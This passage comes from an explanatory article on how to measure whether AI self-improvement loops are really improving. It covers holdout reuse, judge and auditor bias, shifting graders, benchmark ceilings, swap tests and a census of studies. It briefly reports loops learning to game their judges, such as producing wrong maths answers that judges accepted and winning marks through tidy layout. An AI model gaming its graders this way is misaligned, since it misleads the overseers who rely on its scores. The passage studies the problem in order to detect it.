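Using new test tasks in every round would avoid most of this, but good tasks are expensive. If the loop reuses them, each score reveals a little information about the test that later candidates can exploit. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier ways to limit this leak. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, lets researchers query a hidden test set through mechanisms such as differential privacy, which adds enough noise that no single item has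 much effect on the answer. The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for competition leaderboards the same year, releases a new score only when an entry is significantly better than the best so far.

Both methods make small changes harder to see. Noise blurs them, and a developer who uses the Ladder can't tell a slightly better version from a slightly worse one.

Sun and colleagues go further with a method called REUSE, which reports to the improver only which candidate it accepted, if any. REUSE compares each candidate with the current system, using only the tasks on which exactly one of them succeeds, and calculates how likely the result would be if the candidate were no better. If the two differ on 40 tasks, an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level would accept the candidate if it won at least 26. In a loop with eight candidates per round and a 5 per cent limit on the chance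 of any error in the whole run, REUSE would require at least 31 wins in the first round and more in later rounds.

It has to be this strict because even accept-or-reject decisions reveal something about the test. With one candidate per round, three decisions can turn out in eight ways, and each could lead the improver to propose a different fourth candidate. REUSE divides its error limit among all the comparisons that could arise in any of these histories. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is about

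$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $d$ is the share of tasks on which the two systems differ, and $\delta$ is the part of the error limit assigned to that comparison. With 2,000 tasks, eight candidates per round and $d$ at 10 per cent, this is 2.7 points in round one. In round 100, after five accepted changes, it is 6.9 points. REUSE can therefore reject a series of real improvements late in a run, so protection against a false rise can produce a false plateau. Sun and colleagues prove that, for one class of rules, some increase in the threshold is unavoidable.

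The researchers tested the method on a program that predicts the type of forest cover on a piece of land. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds, and they repeated the experiment 30 times. The table gives results for an evaluation set of 2,000 examples. They measured true gains on 50,000 separate examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False acceptances, all runs | True final gain |
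|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Ordinary 5 per cent test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Error limit split evenly over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Under the worst rule in the full comparison, 20.7 per cent of accepted changes were false, while REUSE accepted no false ones. REUSE probably did better than the even split because it assigns more of its error limit to the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find.

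But keeping the highest score produced an equally good program. The false acceptances did little harm, and the final score overstated the true gain by only 0.43 points. In this experiment, REUSE's advantage was a trustworthy record of which changes had helped. The improver also had 20,000 other examples to learn from, which few agent benchmarks could provide. Sun and colleagues tested the method on only this one prediction task.

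The small overstatement agrees with evidence from ImageNet, an image-recognition dataset, and from competitions on the website Kaggle. Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite studies that found less overfitting there than worst-case theory predicts. One likely reason is that the theory allows for an opponent who uses every score to extract information about the test, whereas most researchers try ideas they expect to work in general. This is less reassuring for harness loops, because agents can write edits for individual failures, and Xia and colleagues found overfitting in their experiment.

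### Errors that the judge and the auditor share

Fresh tasks remove the luck of a particular test set, but they don't correct a mistaken way of marking. Chen and colleagues express this with a bias $b$, the extra marks that the loop's judge gives for something other than quality. If $\lambda$ measures how strongly the auditor shares that bias, then on average

$$\text{audited gain} = \text{true gain} + \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}})$$

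Suppose the judge gives higher scores to answers with a tidier layout. During the run, the answers improve by 2 points in substance, and their tidier layout adds another 20 points to the judge's score. The judge's score therefore rises by 22 points, and the score from an auditor with $\lambda = 0.6$ rises by 14. Testing on new questions would give the same figures, because the model's answers to them are just as tidy. A larger test set would make the auditor's figure more precise, but 12 of the 14 points would still come from layout.

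$\lambda$ is 1 if the auditor is the same judge used in the same way, and 0 if the auditor's errors are unrelated to the judge's. It can also be negative if the auditor penalizes what the judge rewards. Such an auditor would understate the gain and might report a plateau that doesn't exist.

Using an auditor model from another developer doesn't guarantee a low $\lambda$. In Zhou's maths loop, judges from three model families all accepted most of the wrong answers that the loop had learned to produce. The auditor's overstatement also grows over a run if the loop keeps selecting for the bias. If each accepted change raises $b$ by at least half a point, then after 20 changes an auditor with $\lambda = 0.6$ overstates the gain by at least 6 points.

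To estimate $\lambda$, researchers need answers whose quality they can check without the judge, such as by running code or asking experts. These answers should come from the trained model, because the original model may seldom have written the kind that fools the judge. Such checks take little work for programming but a lot for essays or research papers, where a model judge would save the most labour.

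*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a loop that improves agents, including some that write mathematical proofs, together with the evaluators that score them. The evolved proof-writer beat a human-designed baseline when the marking panel included the system's own grader. Chen and colleagues report that this advantage disappeared without that grader, with the evolved system scoring 4.03 and the baseline 4.08.

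### When the judge changes during the run

Some self-improvement loops change their graders on purpose, because a fixed benchmark can't directly score a research paper or a proof, and a model can learn to exploit a fixed judge. But a new judge may mark on a different scale. If each new judge is 5 points more generous, a model whose writing never improves will still score 5 points higher with each change of judge.

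| Version of the writer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Version 2 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Version 3 | 60 | 65 | 70 |

If each judge marks only the version from its own round, the loop records 60, 65 and 70, even though the scores within any single column are the same. The error can also hide progress. If the writer improved by 5 points per round while each new judge was 5 points stricter than the last, the recorded score would stay at 60.

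*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* limits the problem by changing its evaluators only between stretches of the search, called epochs, so scores within an epoch are comparable. The system also checks each replacement grader against fixed labels. This check can show that the new grader is more accurate on the labelled examples, but it doesn't make proof scores from different graders comparable.

A researcher could do that by having one frozen judge mark every version, although that judge has its own biases. Having every judge mark every version would also show whether the judges disagree about which version is best, in which case no adjustment for generosity would make their scores comparable. The number of sets of marks rises with the square of the number of rounds, so ten versions and ten judges require 100 sets instead of ten. Of the 14 studies in Chen and colleagues' census whose systems changed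 their own evaluators or tests, eight did not report even a simple fixed reference.

### Tests with no room left

Epoch's capability index assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. On such a curve, five models separated by equal steps in capability might score 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3, even though each step in capability is the same size.

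QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level maths problems, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A system much better at maths could now beat the 97.6 per cent score by at most 2.4 points.

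The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the test changed between them. It began with 50 problems, and the corrected version described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) has 43. The update addressed errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. Such errors can lower the highest score a system can reach.

METR's time-horizon suite reaches its limit when a model fails too few tasks for METR to locate its time horizon. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates 214 minutes for GPT-5. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate was at least 16 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the next three models had true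 horizons of 20, 40 and 80 hours, the suite might show only that all three were above 16.

Longer tasks would restore the measurement, but they take a lot of work to build. A skilled person has to work a full week to establish the length of one 40-hour task, and a reliable average requires several people.

A score can also stall far below 100 per cent because of the test conditions. Zhou and colleagues, who built Athanor, first limited the length of answers. Under that limit, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 56.8 on the development tests, while the ordinary instruction-following version scored 66.4. With a longer limit and different sampling settings, the reasoning model scored 80.5 and the ordinary one 66.5, so a loop that chose between them by the first scores would have discarded the better model. On tasks that require a series of actions,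 the reasoning model went from 0 to 93.1 per cent, because it had been reaching the length limit before it could act.

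## Measurements that would reveal a plateau

A score can go flat because the system has stopped improving, because it has already reached the test's maximum score, or because the grader has become stricter. Each cause produces a different combination of other measurements, so researchers who record several measures in every round can usually tell them apart. They need a separate experiment to find out whether the improver has got better.

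### What to record in each round

Suppose the development score rises from 50 to 70 while the audit score for the same versions stays at 50. The loop has probably overfitted. To find out what it has overfitted to, researchers can have the loop's judge mark answers to fresh tasks and an independent grader mark answers to the loop's own tasks. If the loop's judge gives about 70 on the fresh tasks, the system has adapted to that judge. If the independent grader gives about 70 on the loop's tasks, the system has adapted to those tasks.

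With 64 answers to every problem, researchers can calculate both pass@1 and pass@64 from the same sample. If pass@1 rises while pass@64 falls, the model's range of solutions is probably narrowing, but researchers should read some of its earlier correct answers to problems it no longer solves, in case those were lucky guesses.

Counting different correct solutions is an unreliable way to measure variety, because the count falls whenever accuracy does, as in the 15-round self-play run. A fairer measure is how often two randomly chosen correct solutions to the same problem use different methods.

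An average score can also rise on easy problems alone, so researchers should track the hard ones separately and measure their baseline with fresh attempts, not the attempts used to identify them. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, about 66 will remain unsolved after eight attempts. Eight more attempts would solve about 22 of those without any training, which would look like progress.

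When a model judges its own answers, the generation–verification gap shows whether it can still learn from those judgements. Researchers have to measure the gap with an answer key or tests, since the model may not recognise its own mistakes. If the gap has closed, further rounds need a new training signal. If the gap is still 10 points but accuracy has stopped rising, the model is still picking out better answers but not learning from them during training.

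Gains also need to be reported with the resources used, because the gain per round can shrink while the gain per hour of computing grows. Chen and colleagues distinguish the computing that the finished system uses per task, the computing that the loop spends on search or training, and the total resources used, including failed candidates and human work. Two loops that make the same number of proposals can differ widely in all three.

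| Pattern over several rounds | Likely diagnosis | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Development score up, audit flat | Overfitting, or luck in selection | Exchange the judges and tasks, as above |
| pass@1 up, pass@k down | Narrowing | Read the solutions that disappeared |
| pass@1 and pass@k both down | Wrong answers are displacing right ones | Regrade by hand in case only the format changed |
| Development and audit flat, harder test up | Test ceiling | Look for errors in the remaining questions |
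| All tests flat, with room left on each | Plateau in the system | Add new problems, a better verifier or a larger model |
| Average up, hard problems flat | Gains come from easy problems | Rebalance the training data |
| Audit flat, generation–verification gap near zero | The judge has no useful signal left | Substitute an outside verifier |
| Audit flat, gap still large | Training isn't absorbing the better answers | Change the training recipe |
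| Trained skill up, other skills down | Regression | Test the other skills in several answer formats |

### Why one run can't show a better improver

None of these measures shows whether the improver has changed, because in an ordinary run the system it works on changes too. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If a run applies an earlier improver to A and a later one to B, the measured gain rises from 0.1 to 0.8 even though the later improver is no better.

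| | Gain from system A | Gain from system B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (not observed) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (not observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

The later improver appears eight times as good, though the two improvers are equally good on either system. Matching the starting scores doesn't help, since both are already zero. More runs don't help either if they always pair the same improver with the same system. The comparison can also understate improvement, because gains can shrink near a ceiling while the improver gets better.

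A swap test fills in the missing cells by running both improvers on the same system.

### Results of three improver tests

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used an improver, a simple program that asks a language model for better versions of another program and returns the one that scores highest. The improver rewrote its own code in each round. The researchers then ran the successive improvers on the same starting program, which had to work out a hidden rule from examples, some of them mislabelled.

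With GPT-4, the average score on 50 unseen cases rose over one to three rounds. One improved version also beat the original improver on five new kinds of task, by margins from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to 54 points on a logic problem. With GPT-3.5, the average score fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3 per cent. In some of those runs, most proposals made the program worse, so the loop selected an improver that returned every program unchanged, including its own code.

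Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver can get better at ordinary tasks without getting better at rewriting itself. The GPT-4 result therefore shows that the improver got better, but not that its gains would compound.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, MetaRSI, that changes a model's training data, harness and weights. After each round, or "term", a higher-level procedure rewrites the instructions that govern these changes. The researchers ran one term on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, and made two copies of the result. They then improved one copy using the original instructions and the other using the rewritten ones, with equal budgets and the same hidden tests. The rewritten instructions added an average of 7.2 points over four benchmarks, compared with 4.9 for the originals.

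This is good evidence that the improver got better at improving this particular system. The rewritten version could draw on the record of a full term with the same model, so it may have adapted to that model's weaknesses. A swap test on a different model would show how general the gain is. Some of the tests are also small. The largest advantage, 3.3 points, amounts to solving two more of 60 competition maths problems. The figures are averages over five runs, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but the result could still depend on which problems were chosen.

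A better improver also didn't prevent a slowdown. Tan and colleagues continued both branches to a fifth term. By then, the gain per term fell from 4.9 to 0.7 points with the original improver and from 7.2 to 1.4 with the one that kept being rewritten. They define a plateau as a term that adds at most 1.5 points, and the branches reached it in terms four and five. Only term two is a swap test, because the improvers worked on different systems after that.

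In another experiment, six frontier models improved their own harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The average score started at 80.0 and rose by 7.3, 2.8 and then 1.2 points in successive terms. The limited room left for improvement explains some of this slowdown but probably not all of it, because the share of remaining errors removed in each term also fell, from 37 to 22 to 12 per cent.

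AIDE² has one research agent rewrite the code of another and grades each new version on AI research tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIDE² accepted 7 of 99 rewrites in an eight-day run, and 2 and 4 in two further runs. If all three runs were equally long, their average of 4.3 is almost exactly the number that a loop of 99 useless rewrites would accept by luck. Four benchmarks that played no part in selection give much better evidence of progress. On these, the final agent beat the original and matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years.

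The human-made agent did all the rewriting in the eight-day run, so all the gains came from a fixed improver. For the swap test, Srikanth and colleagues had the best agent from the first 50 steps do the rewriting and compared it with the human-made agent. Both started from the same code and completed three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-made one, a result the researchers call inconclusive.

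Such a small experiment could easily miss a real difference. If final grades typically varied by 0.01 from run to run, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.008, four times the observed difference. The grades were also development scores, since the loop used them to select rewrites. Doing the six runs one after another at the pace of the main run would take 24 days, and the researchers describe a decisive test as prohibitively costly.

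### Less work for the same improvement

The new AIDE² agent approached its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-made agent. Three runs are too few to rely on this result, but differences of this kind matter under a criterion Sunehag (2026) proposes in *From Grind to Grasp*. By this criterion, a system shows positive "recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build needs less work for a similar next step, or gets further with the same resources and information. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue over a sequence of systems.

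Measuring how much work an improver needs to reach a fixed score is especially useful near a ceiling. If two improvers both bring a system to the highest score its base model allows, their final scores are equal even if one is better and took half as many steps.

The criterion also distinguishes recursion from speed, since a company that does more work each month can make improvements more often even if each one takes more work. The result can depend on whether researchers count human or machine work. Sunehag points out that total machine computation per improvement can rise while human effort falls, so a study should report both measures.

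### Three scores don't fix a ceiling

Researchers who see gains shrinking may want to estimate where they will end. Suppose a loop scores 50, 58 and 62 in successive rounds. The gains are 8 and 4 points, and if each future gain is half the one before, the score will approach 66. In general, for scores $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_2$ with a constant ratio below 1 between gains, the limit is

$$S_0 + \frac{(S_1 - S_0)^2}{2S_1 - S_0 - S_2}$$

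The denominator is the amount by which the second gain fell short of the first, here 4 points. A test of 600 questions has a standard error of about 2 points at these scores. If the errors in the three scores are independent, the denominator's standard error is 4.9 points, which is larger than the denominator. The table shows the effect of moving the last two scores in opposite directions by half a standard error or a whole one.

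| Scores | Gains | Ratio of gains | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 60 | 10, 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 50, 59, 61 | 9, 2 | 0.22 | 61.6 |
| 50, 58, 62 | 8, 4 | 0.50 | 66 |
| 50, 57, 63 | 7, 6 | 0.86 | 99 |
| 50, 56, 64 | 6, 8 | 1.33 | none |

Changing two scores by one point each moves the estimated ceiling from 66 to 99. If every version answers the same questions, the errors partly cancel and the extreme rows become less likely. Cutting the standard error to half a point would take about 16 times as many questions, and three scores would still be too few to show that the ratio stays constant.

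### Fitting an S-shaped curve

Long training runs give researchers many more points to fit. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted the equation

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of answers that are correct after $C$ hours of computing, $R_0$ is the starting share and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the point at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises.

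The researchers trained models on maths problems and measured progress on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. For a model with 8 billion weights, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours and predicted the next 50,000. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 hours to predict performance up to 45,000. Both runs followed the predictions closely.

The method worked best for stable training recipes, and the fits normally left out the first 1,500 hours. The curve can only rise towards a ceiling, so it can't predict a rise followed by a fall, as happened in the 15-round self-play runs.

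A fitted ceiling also applies to only one model, dataset and recipe. When Khatri and colleagues used higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that looked better early on had lower ceilings, so a developer who chose by early scores could pick the wrong one.

Predicting performance in a run twice as long is a weak test of whether performance has a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a formula in which performance rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute and never levels off. Both fitted the training data with an average $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Both predicted performance reliably up to about twice the compute in maths, but less reliably in coding and planning.

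A hypothetical run shows why the two formulas are hard to tell apart. Suppose accuracy starts at 30 per cent and has a ceiling of 60, with $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}000$ hours. After 50,000 hours, accuracy is 55 per cent. At 100,000 hours, the S-shaped curve predicts 57.3 per cent, and a formula without a ceiling that continues the current slope predicts 57.9. At 800,000 hours, the predictions are 59.6 and 66.6 per cent. Researchers would have to run the loop far beyond 100,000 hours to tell which formula is right.

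### How often researchers run these tests

Chen and colleagues measured current practice in 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement.

| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Development and audit scores for the same rounds | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| Audits of two or more runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
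| A comparison that used the same budget as the loop | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| A swap test on matched budgets, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

Of the 22 studies not counted in the last row, 19 still made some comparison. Three ran both improvers from the same start without stating that the budgets matched, seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, and nine made some other comparison. Across all 26 studies, 23 made a comparison, and the result favoured the proposed method in 22 of them. Most of those comparisons can't distinguish a better improver from an easier starting point. STOP and MetaRSI are two of the four studies whose comparisons can. AIDE² isn't among the 26 because it doesn't claim a better improver.

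The census has its own measurement problem because an AI assistant did most of the coding. To check this coding, a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which codes came from whom. The third reader sided with the person 174 times and with the AI-assisted coding three times. Overall, the AI-assisted codes were right in 81 per cent of the 900 cases.

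The errors made the studies look more rigorous than they were. In the corrected sample, 22 studies call their systems recursive self-improvement. Of these, 45 per cent used tasks free of selection and 14 per cent audited repeated runs, compared with 60 and 22 per cent in the full census. The sample is too small for precise corrections. The count of four swap tests is more reliable, because a person coded the improver comparisons separately and Chen and colleagues then applied a stricter rule. All these figures cover only what papers report, so an experiment that a team ran but did not report counts as missing.

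### A protocol for one loop

1. Before the first round, set aside audit tasks and a harder test, and choose a grader whose errors are unrelated to those of the loop's judge. Check that grader on answers from the trained model as well as the original.
2. Define a plateau as an upper limit on the gain, for example a 95 per cent interval that lies below 1 point over three rounds. A gain that merely fails to reach statistical significance isn't enough, since a small test would make any loop look finished. If the versions being compared differ on a tenth of the tasks, this limit takes about 4,000 audit tasks.
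3. Save every version, and record the computing it used, the failed candidates and any repairs people made.
4. Take all the measures in the diagnostic table at rounds chosen in advance. Keep the audit results from whoever runs the loop until the end, so that nobody can use them to choose a version.
5. Repeat the whole loop from the same start, preferably at least five times, and report the spread. Run it once more with shuffled feedback to measure how much of the gain is luck.
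6. If the score flattens, continue from that version in separate branches, one with no changes, one with new problems, one with a better verifier and one with a larger model. The branches that start improving again point to the cause.
7. Run an early and a late improver on both an early and a late version of the system, with equal budgets. Record the work each needs to reach a fixed gain as well as its final score.

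Few teams have the resources to do all of this. A team that wants to claim only that its final system is better can skip the swap test and the repeated loops, but it still needs the audit.

### The same protocol for a laboratory

A laboratory can't rerun a year of research, but it can run the swap test on a smaller scale. It would give similar teams equal staff and chips, assign each an older or a newer AI model, and ask them to improve either last year's training recipe or this year's. Since there are few teams, each could work under several of these conditions in random order. Independent evaluators would check that the improvements hold at full scale. The table shows hypothetical results, measured as research progress per month relative to the older model working on last year's recipe.

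| | Last year's recipe | This year's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Newer model | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Ordinary company records would show only the change from 1.0 to 1.2. The experiment separates it into a 1.5-fold gain from better AI and a 20 per cent loss because further improvements are harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares these two effects on a logarithmic scale to calculate a reproduction number. In this example, the number is $\ln 1.5 / \ln(1/0.8)$, or about 1.8, if the whole gain carries over into the next model. If only half carries over, the number is 0.9 and the loop damps its improvements. The laboratory therefore also has to track how many of the teams' improvements reach the next model and still work there.

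The teams using the older model would lose some productivity during the trial. The trial would also have to keep the groups from sharing code and ideas, or the teams using the older model would benefit from the newer one. METR had no such comparison when it assessed Anthropic.

Finally, the laboratory should record how long an improvement takes to speed up research. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a six-month development cycle, the effect of an improvement would take over three and a half years to double, so a year of steady benchmark growth can't rule out a self-sustaining loop.
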